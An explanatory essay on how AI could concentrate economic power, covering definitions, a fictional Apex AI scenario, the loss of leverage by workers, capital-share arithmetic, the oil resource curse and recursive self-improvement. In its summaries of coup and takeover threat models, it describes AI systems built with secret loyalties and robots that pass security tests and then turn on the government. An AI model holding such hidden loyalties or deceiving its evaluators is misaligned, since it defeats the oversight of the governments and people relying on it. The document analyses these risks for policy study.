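# Economic power concentrated by AI, and the case for making its infrastructure visible and accountable

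## What does it mean for AI to concentrate economic power?

Power concentration happens when a small group becomes able to make a society's important decisions without effective checks. Companies, armies and governments need many people to carry out their leaders' plans, and those people can bargain, refuse or leave, which limits what leaders can do. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems did most of the work, leaders would need far fewer people, and whoever owned the systems could act on a large scale with the agreement of very few others. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and which version of it to fear most.

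Economic control is power that comes from owning or directing the production, income and infrastructure on which others depend. It is less conspicuous than the coups and other seizures of the state that much of the discussion concerns. A company with this control can get its way by setting terms, withholding supply or moving its investment elsewhere, and may break no law in doing so.

### How it differs from inequality, monopoly and AI takeover

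The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship will get their way despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs adapt this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. By this definition, we learn little about a company's power when its customers are glad to buy from it, and more when customers, workers or a government object and the company goes ahead anyway.

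Inequality is a gap in what people have, and the gap can be large even when power is fairly widely spread. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with the observation that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. Those three men still cannot rewrite a country's tax code by themselves. The public can also lose its say even when redistribution works. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar sketched a United States that still holds elections but where nobody has a job. Candidates compete over state handouts, voters go along because they are getting richer, and a small set of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

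A monopolist controls the supply of one good. It can overcharge, but its customers still earn their income elsewhere, vote, sue and shop around for everything else, and a competition authority that does not depend on the company can try to break it up. Monopoly gradually becomes concentrated power when the good is an input to nearly everything, so that customers, and perhaps the authority, cannot work without it.

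In an AI takeover, an AI system ends up in charge against the wishes of the people who built it. 80,000 Hours restricts its profile to cases where humans hold the power, though it allows that many scenarios would involve some of both. It also distinguishes concentration from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, possibly without anyone planning it. In the extreme, gradual disempowerment could leave no human with any power, whereas concentration always leaves some humans in charge. Research that makes AI systems reliably obey their operators would help prevent a takeover, but it could also make concentration easier, because people seeking power might otherwise be held back partly by fear that the AI would turn on them.

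These terms don't yet have settled definitions. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post that accompanied the profile, Hadshar reports that some people find the distinction between human and AI takeover not very meaningful. Some worry only about rule by one person or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people holding unchecked power. Economic concentration is probably closer to the larger group, because the wealth from AI could go to a whole sector rather than a single owner.

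### A three-part definition, and an invented company

Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to *acquire* enough power, they must use that power to severely *disempower* a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become *entrenched*, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Apex AI, a fictional company in 80,000 Hours' profile, illustrates how the conditions work. In 2029, Apex builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. Rivals begin their own within months. Apex now partly meets the first condition through what Stead and Hobbs call asymmetric software access, where only one or a few actors can use the most advanced systems. If Apex sold its systems to anyone at a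 modest price, paid its taxes and sometimes lost court cases, it would be very rich but would not meet the second condition.

In this version of the story, the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the best tools. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give them 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI systems. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails.

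That meets the second condition because the elected official who tried to check Apex had to rely on analysis from systems that ran on Apex's own technology, and the citizens who might have backed him mostly asked Apex or Paradox models for advice. A company winning a merger fight would not meet the condition on its own, since that already happens today.

By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members hear. This appears to meet the third condition. Stead and Hobbs list several ways power can become entrenched, and Apex fits at least two of them, because society has come to depend on the technology and people no longer have work or cooperation to withhold.

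Entrenchment is the awkward part of the definition because it depends on whether anyone could undo an arrangement later, which an observer in the story's 2032 could not have known. Since entrenchment can be confirmed only after the damage has set in, any warning would have to come from the first condition, through evidence about who has acquired what. People can in principle collect that evidence early.

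### The economic route

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. A head of state might order engineers to make military AI loyal to him personally, or a company's chief executive might plant secret loyalties in systems that the government later buys. The second is economic forces, which might make some actors so wealthy that they can influence or bypass institutions. The third is epistemic interference, which erodes people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest, whether through secrecy, the speed of change, biased AI advisers or deliberate manipulation.

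The routes reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, which helps with a power grab, and control of a leading company or government makes it easier to amass wealth. A public that cannot tell what is happening will not stop a power grab or the concentration of wealth. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar says that her colleague Tom Davidson puts more emphasis on power grabs than she does.

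The economic route is the subject here, with secrecy as the piece of the epistemic route that bears on it most directly. It runs through automated production, meaning work that AI systems, robots and automated plant do with few or no human workers. The profile gives it three forms:

- Governments might lose their self-interested reason to serve citizens, because AI companies and not working people would supply most of the revenue.
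- One company or country might outgrow the rest of the world combined. An industrial explosion, the rapid physical growth that would follow if automated factories built more automated factories, could speed this up.
- The leader in AI might claim resources in space before anyone else arrives.

The profile calls all three quite speculative and lists factors that could limit concentration. The intelligence explosion might fizzle or never start. Competition might keep good models cheap and widely available, and legislatures might redistribute the gains. Hadshar also said in the interview that if AI stayed at its current level permanently, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

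Current shares of world output show how far away the extreme is. The profile's baseline is that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The country figure is slightly too low. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts from October 2026, gives the United States $32.64 trillion of a world total just over $128 trillion, or about 25.5%. The company figure holds. Amazon has overtaken Walmart as the world's largest company by revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and Halverson's *Amazon wrestles No. 1 spot away from Walmart on Fortune 500 list* puts its 2025 revenue at $717 billion. That is 0.6% of that year's world output, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118.2 trillion.

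Amazon's true share is even smaller than 0.6%, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while a country's output counts only the value added at each stage. Amazon also needs around 1.5 million people to run, according to the profile. A business of that size with a few hundred employees would be unprecedented.

Still, economic control depends on how much others rely on a company, which share of output doesn't measure. A company that is tiny relative to the world economy can hold something everyone else needs. In AI, this can happen at several points between the chip factory and the final user.

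### How chips, data centres, clouds, models and customers depend on one another

Specialised chips in data centres supply the compute that AI needs. The smallest unit of compute is the operation, a single arithmetic step by a chip. Engineers measure a model's training by the total number of operations it takes, and the capacity of a group of chips by the number of operations it can perform each second.

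1. **Chips.** Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. A design is worth little without a factory that can make it.
2. **Data centres.** An owner installs the chips in a building with cooling and a large power supply, and networks them into a cluster, which is a set of chips that can work on one task together.
3. **Cloud services.** Many companies would rather rent compute than build a data centre, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it to them. Amazon's cloud business brought in $129 billion of its 2025 revenue, as Halverson reports.
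4. **Models.** A frontier developer, a company that builds models at or near the highest capability of the day, uses a cluster to train a model and then needs more compute every time someone runs it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training one model, Grok-4.
5. **Customers.** Businesses, public bodies and individuals use the models, often inside other software. Their payments, together with investors' money, fund the next order of chips.

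AI infrastructure is the usual name for the physical and rented base of this chain: chips, data centres, their power supply and cloud services.

AI developers and chip designers depend on each other, since a developer can't train models without chips and a chip designer would be in trouble if its few big buyers stopped ordering. Who can dictate terms depends on how easily each side could replace the other. A developer that can move its work between several clouds has decent bargaining power, but less than it seems if all of those clouds need the same chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, similarly make it easier for customers to switch developers, but customers still have to find compute to run them. Stead and Hobbs argue that the danger arises when infrastructure becomes indispensable to governments, industries and critical systems, because its owner could then resist regulation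 as well as set prices.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not the public can use them. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them. A developer whose models could do most kinds of valuable work might earn more by using the best ones to enter other businesses itself instead of selling access to them. Its sales of AI services would then be a poor measure of its capabilities, and outsiders would learn more from the size of its computing clusters and what ran on them.

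### Visibility, accountability and control

Visibility means that people outside an organisation can learn what it owns, runs and does. If Apex opens a large data centre, for example, a regulator might know that the building exists, who owns it and roughly how many chips it holds. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* suggests that knowing "who is using which AI capabilities with how much compute" might help against several routes to concentration at once, which is attractive when nobody knows which route matters most.

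The regulator's knowledge may be only as reliable as what Apex reports. Verifying a declaration means checking it against evidence that whoever made it does not control. If Apex reports that a building is half empty but the electricity supplier's meter shows a full load, the regulator has reason to ask why.

Apex is accountable if it has a duty to explain its conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. A regulator with this power can require Apex to say what the cluster is training and for whom, and can fine the company if the answer is false or the use is unlawful. Visibility alone does not create this duty, since a journalist who sees the same building in a satellite photograph has no right to a reply from Apex.

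Control is the ability to direct the data centre or shut it down. A government can have control without the other abilities. For example, a ministry might have legal authority to cut the electricity without knowing when to use it. Control is also the most dangerous of these abilities to hand over, because a government that could switch off any company's compute at will would hold a great deal of unchecked power. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

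## Why might automation weaken the public's hold on those in power?

An official who orders the electricity to a data centre cut off still needs an engineer to do it, police in case the owner resists, and taxpayers to fund them. Any of these people could refuse. Several recent works on AI argue that this dependence on other people is much of what keeps rulers and owners in check, and that automation could end it. Their shared argument has four steps:

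1. Rulers and owners need workers to produce things, taxpayers to fund the state, officials to run it, and soldiers and police to enforce its decisions.
2. That need gives people leverage. They can strike, emigrate, refuse orders or revolt, so those in charge have a selfish reason to look after them.
3. AI systems and robots could do most of this work, and people would lose leverage as the need for them shrank.
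4. Formal rights such as the vote may not hold without leverage, because a right restrains a ruler only if somebody can make the ruler respect it.

If this argument is right, the public could lose its hold on those in power without anyone repealing a law. Few people would dispute that rulers need other people. The claim that AI could replace those people is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument also makes two political claims, that being needed gives people leverage over rulers and that people's rights depend on this leverage. The history of oil-rich countries offers a partial test of both.

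### What people can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most general version of the argument. People steer economies and governments explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because both need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more and that we overlook it because no society has ever lacked it. In the United States, about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Because the economy is mostly people making things for other people, it produces much of what they want without anyone having to demand it.

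Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments depend on people for taxes, security forces and the working of the law. A government funded by taxes on skilled work has a reason to pay for schools. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A government also can't badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its soldiers, because they might refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. The law depends on people too, because judges and officials use discretion when they apply it. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, citizens might need an AI to find out what their rights were.

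*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those institutions' hold on power, whether by voting or by revolt. Technology companies do their engineers' laundry, for example, because an unhappy engineer can leave for a competitor. If AI does the engineering, the company has no reason to keep up the laundry service, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep up the schools.

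One objection is that people will always want some things from other people. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for instance. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts this but replies that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school. This reply seems to assume what the argument was supposed to show, which is that parents have lost both their savings and their votes. Parents who still had either could use them to pay for a teacher or demand one.

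Another objection is that companies need customers, but the reply to this one is stronger. Serving ordinary consumers is profitable today because they have most of the spending power. Companies and states could sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another, and company owners have many aims of their own to spend money on.

### Where the versions differ

Dean Ball (2026), whose Strategic Futures team at OpenAI studies how free societies should adapt to AI, focused on the state in the September 2026 essay that launched the company's AI Futures blog. States have always needed soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy to exert force, and have paid for them by taxing people's wages and production. With autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres, a state might no longer need a bargain with society as a whole. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for guarantees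 that have no power behind them, and argues that people can be on their way to losing their influence even while elections continue. He writes in his own name, but his employer is one of the companies that such a shift could make powerful.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a deliberate seizure of power by a small group or a single person. Advanced AI could make this easier in three ways:

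- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** The chief executive of an AI company has its systems build a next generation that secretly serves him. Military robots might pass every security test and turn on the government once it has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep to themselves AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion or hacking.

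Once in power, the new rulers could replace striking workers with AI, and eventually even the supporters who had helped them.

These works differ on who would end up in charge. Davidson and colleagues describe one person or a very small group taking power, most likely heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects. In *The Intelligence Curse*, power goes to states and large companies that humans probably still control, "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems, with no human in charge. In their account, companies hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, governments do the same for fear of falling behind other countries, and those that refuse lose out. In the milder version, people grow richer, but markets and governments respond to them less and less. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and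 raw materials until many struggle to afford necessities.

A coup also needs less automation than the slower routes, which require AI to replace workers across most of the economy. A leader with an obedient robot army could stage a coup while most people still had jobs, although a general strike might still hurt him. The danger of a coup could therefore come first, and generous payments for the unemployed would not make a country safer from it.

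The remedies differ for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones, and they want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would do little about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Ball prefers a balance of power to the most radical decentralisation, because he doesn't want any malicious individual to be able to harm thousands of people. He also wants high-stakes AI actions to be traceable to someone responsible. Drago and Laine put more weight on technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. *The Intelligence Curse* assumes a fairly gradual transition with several competing powers, so its argument doesn't depend on one company or country outgrowing all the others.

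### How much income could go to the owners of machines?

Economists often track the balance between workers and owners through capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners of productive assets rather than to workers. Capital here includes factories, robots and data centres as well as money. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later reworked into *The Intelligence Curse*, makes this point in response to readers who took the term more narrowly.

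A standard formula for output is Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets capital's weight, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose that competition pays capital what one more unit of it would add to output. Multiplying that payment by the amount of capital and dividing by total output gives

capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

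The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by about 2% when the elasticity is 2, but by only about 0.5% when it is 0.5.

Let a be 0.4, so that workers start with 60% of income, as in the United States. Then let capital per worker rise from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and 100^0.5 is 10, so the capital share rises to 4/(4 + 0.6), or about 87%. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and 100^−1 is 0.01, so the share falls to 0.004/(0.004 + 0.6), or about 0.7%.

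| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share at K/L = 1 | At K/L = 10 | At K/L = 100 | Wage at K/L = 100, as a multiple of its starting level | Output lost at K/L = 100 if all workers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 6% | 0.7% | 2.7 | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6.3 | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 68% | 87% | 4.6 | 24% |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is low, machines are of little use without people to work alongside them. A hundredfold increase in machines then makes people relatively scarce, and nearly all the income goes to them. Machines can do the work themselves when the elasticity is high.

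The last column is probably the best guide to workers' leverage. With an elasticity of 2, a strike by every worker would cut the economy's output by 84% before the increase in capital and by 24% after it. The owners could survive the smaller loss.

Wages rise in every row, including the one where workers lose most of their power to disrupt. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) similarly estimates that labour's share of income in all twelve industrialised economies it examines is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced the share would raise pay. The result assumes a competitive economy, and market power could change it. But it suggests that people's pay might rise for years while their bargaining position got worse.

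The formula also holds a and r fixed, whereas AI might change both by taking over more kinds of task. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, as the fraction of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. We therefore can't use past estimates of the elasticity alone to predict which row of the table will apply. A lot depends on whether there remain some essential tasks that AI can't do, because the people who did them would be very well paid and hard to ignore.

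A high capital share concentrates power only if few people own the capital. Suppose capital's share of national income rises from 40% to 87%. If 1% of people owned all the capital, the whole increase would go to them, but if everyone owned an equal stake, incomes would be no less equal than before. *Resolving the automation paradox* likewise warns of danger to democratic stability if workers don't own a significant part of the capital. Even equal ownership would not settle who decides what the machines do, since someone with a tiny stake in an enormous fund has little say.

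### What oil-rich countries suggest

Oil lets a government raise a lot of money with few workers, so oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a real-world test of the argument. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", one that lives on payments from abroad. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* recounts his observation that such a government does not need to tax its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and better able to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan.

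Much of the statistical evidence supports him, at least for countries that were already autocracies. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

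Ross describes a field experiment consistent with the idea that people watch a government more carefully when they are paying for it. Among 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, and a "windfall" treatment did not. However, what villagers do about local officials may not tell us much about national politics.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, but an oil-rich autocracy may differ from an oil-poor democracy in many ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, with data on some measures going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their tests suggested that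 resources helped democracy.

*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil producers and other countries became democratic at about the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross think a wave of nationalisations caused the change, by giving governments most of the profits from oil in the developing world, which a few international companies had kept before the 1970s. Ross was defending his own earlier work, but his 2015 review reports that another team later confirmed the change.

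Smith and Waldner are still sceptical. They argue that the resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it partly reflects which small states happened to survive. In Latin America, oil producers became democratic. Smith and Waldner suspect that oil may even have helped new democracies consolidate in some regions.

Despite this dispute, oil money that a government controls probably helps some autocracies last. The evidence that it brings down existing democracies is much weaker, and Ross calls the results mixed: some studies find that oil stabilises democracies, some find no effect, and a few find that the effect depends on the country's wealth and the strength of its institutions. The United States and Canada both stayed democratic while they industrialised with the help of large resource revenues. So the oil record gives more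 reason to expect that AI revenue would entrench existing autocracies than that it would turn a rich democracy into an autocracy.

An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, so it shows what happens when a government stops depending on taxpayers, but not what happens when it also stops depending on soldiers and officials. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI would have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and also because AI doesn't run out. A state living on AI would therefore lack the reason oil states have to develop other industries before their wells are empty.

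*The Intelligence Curse* also describes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded quickly and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed in abject poverty, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

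Oman's case supports the claim about leverage more than it supports the usual story about taxes, because Omanis got their hospitals without being needed as taxpayers. It also counts against the more sweeping versions of the resource curse. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), for instance, lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Drago and Laine doubt that people under an autocrat with advanced AI could follow Oman's path, since surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

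### Norway, and the reply that voters can act first

People who think the problem is manageable often cite Norway. It put its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, which *The Intelligence Curse* values at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and a functioning legal system, long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited in the same series, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

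*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, argues that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters in today's rich democracies could tax the profits or buy a public stake in the companies, and direct the money first to people who had lost their jobs.

The vote can evidently protect people who have little labor or military service to withhold. Pensioners do little paid work and almost none of the fighting, yet politicians in democracies court their votes and protect their incomes. But pensioners live in societies where most people still work, and those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect a majority with no economic role, because no democracy has had one. Even Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still depends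 on its workers for much of the rest.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that legislatures must pass it before governments lose their incentive to do so. Voters would still have bargaining power then, but if wages rise before they fall, this may also be when they feel the least need to use it. One rough way to watch for this loss of incentive is to track where government revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests worrying when the revenue of such countries begins to look more like that of Saudi Arabia, where about 75% comes from oil.

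Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could itself weaken the public. If most people lived on payments from the state, the state would have economic leverage over them and would no longer need their taxes. The history of oil gives this some support. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to damage democracy when governments took the profits away from the oil companies. But leaving AI profits with the companies wouldn't solve the problem, because the companies would then have the money and the influence.

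Giving citizens a personal stake in AI capital might work better than paying them benefits from taxes. Their income would not depend on each year's budget, and cancelling it would mean taking property from millions of people at once. A government with loyal AI police could still do that, but people would have a better chance of organising against such a conspicuous act than against a series of small benefit cuts.

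*The Intelligence Curse* considers whether AI could make everyone so rich that none of this would matter. It accepts that abundance would cushion people, but argues that nobody should trust an arrangement they have no power to stop from changing. Neither greed nor rivalry between states has faded as the world has grown richer. The series also accepts that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but argues that incentives shape societies in the long run. Its example is that bronze weapons were so scarce that they favoured a small warrior elite, whereas iron could arm much of the population and so spread power more widely. Such weapons spread slowly, however, and a legislature can pass a tax much faster.

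Competition between countries could make such a tax difficult to keep. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay its citizens might fall behind one that spent the money on data centres, as *The Intelligence Curse* warns. A modest tax would probably survive, since countries already fund large welfare states while competing with one another. The pressure to cut the tax would be much greater if a small lead in AI could grow into a very large one, because a government might then see any spending on its citizens as a risk to its independence.

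## Could one company or country come to control most of the economy?

A company or country that got ahead in AI might keep extending its lead, because each advantage could help it gain the next. Its AI would speed up its own AI research. Customers who could find nothing comparable elsewhere would pay high prices for access, and the leader would spend that income on automated factories. Those factories would build more factories, and the leader's output would grow faster than everyone else's until it made up most of the world's. Every one of these steps has to work, even though leads in AI last months and factories take years to build.

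### How a lead of months could become a large gap

Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. She argues that a lead of a few months would matter far more once AI was doing much of the research, because the leader would make more progress in the same time.

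If AI made research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its competitors would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead like this, at around the time AI matches human AI researchers, would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Police forces and armies might then depend on that company to defend them against AI, including its own. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons. Cotra says repeatedly that all this depends on how fast progress becomes.

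In the example, though, the gap lasts only while research is advancing rapidly. The competitor goes through the same acceleration three months later, and if progress then levels off, it catches up three months after the leader reaches the plateau. So the leader has to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one, or extend its lead, perhaps by outbidding its rivals for compute.

Some insiders also expect a lead of roughly three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, asked an audience of about 100 people, around 40% of whom worked at frontier developers, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was about three months, and that the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop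 its AI more safely. This was a show of hands at one talk, so it is weak evidence of what insiders in general expect.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Cotra's argument needs AI to accelerate AI research a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such an acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if nobody added researchers or compute. They focus on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In their basic model, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

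d + (c × a) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another:

- d is the direct effect of having better algorithms on how much researchers improve them each year. It is low when the easy ideas have already gone.
- a is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.
- c is the effect of more capable AI on the amount of yearly improvement.

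If the sum is above 1, making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%, and the growth rate goes up. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put d well below 1. If it were 0.4 for AI, the loop through AI's own research would have to contribute more than 0.6 for the sum to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the figure has been around 9% since coding agents came out. They see ample evidence that it has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% in the near future.

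The difference between 9% and 15% is hard to see from outside. If the effect compounds, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% and four times at 15%, and both would look like rapid progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, likewise concludes that AI research could start to amplify itself before any acceleration was visible, and that it could progress rapidly without amplifying itself.

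The 9% figure is a rough estimate and could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power developers use to run AI systems for research, which is one of the main things they would need to know. Others expect the threshold to matter soon. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. His forecast is compatible with the 9% estimate, which describes the recent past.

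An acceleration could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An AI with many good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. AI might also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one, the total would halve, then fall no further until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues think that "growth spurts" of this kind are likely.

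AI may speed ahead only in a narrow range of skills, a possibility that matters even more for economic control. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, so AI may become superb at making them without improving as quickly at most of the work that customers pay for. The company's research would then accelerate while its revenue remained fairly ordinary.

It also matters whether one company can sustain the acceleration alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. If AI works like that, growth would be fastest when rivals exchange improvements, and a company that pulled ahead and kept its discoveries to itself might slow down.

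### Turning better AI into income

A leader in AI can charge only for the difference between its system and the next best. If a manufacturer would save $10 million a year with the leader's system and $8 million with a rival's, and the rival charges almost nothing, the manufacturer will pay the leader at most about $2 million a year. To earn a monopolist's income, the leader therefore needs its AI to be more useful to customers than any rival's, and a lead on research benchmarks doesn't guarantee that.

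If a company has that gap, it can use money to widen it. Cunningham and colleagues note that their model can describe a single company as well as a whole economy. More capable AI brings in revenue, which the company spends on chips and data to make its AI more capable still. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. A single company can also expand without raising chip prices very much, whereas an entire economy can't. The company would lose that advantage as it grew, long before it produced most of the world's output.

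### The three stages of an industrial explosion

A company probably could not produce most of the world's output with software alone, because much of what people buy is physical. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how automated production could grow very quickly once AI can do human work. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect physical growth to start later than an intelligence explosion and be slower at first, since a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

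In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time, and AI could reorganise whole factories. They estimate a one-off gain of about tenfold in physical output, from multiplying roughly 2 for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, 3 for running ordinary firms more like top firms, and 2 for moving office workers into manual jobs. These factors may overlap, because a well-run firm is partly one whose workers perform well. At this stage, the leader would still depend on a great many people, who could strike.

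Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. No single robot would need to copy itself, as long as a whole network of factories could make every part of another network. Davidson and Hadshar measure growth here by the doubling time of the number of robots, and estimate an initial doubling time of about a year in two ways:

- **How fast factories could pay for more factories.** In 2022, US manufacturers used physical capital worth about 2.1 times the value they added that year. If they had put all of that value into new capital, they could have doubled it in about two years. Paying for labour would lengthen this, but robots could work through the night and AI could manage production better, so the estimate comes down to a year or less.
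- **How fast a robot could pay for itself.** A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual productivity would do six times as much, worth $240,000. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories would have to be built from scratch, however, and rushing would be expensive, which pushes the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in place of engineers and managers brings it back to about a year.

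Davidson and Hadshar trust the factory method more. Their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", which is more cautious than a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had periods of doubling about every two years.

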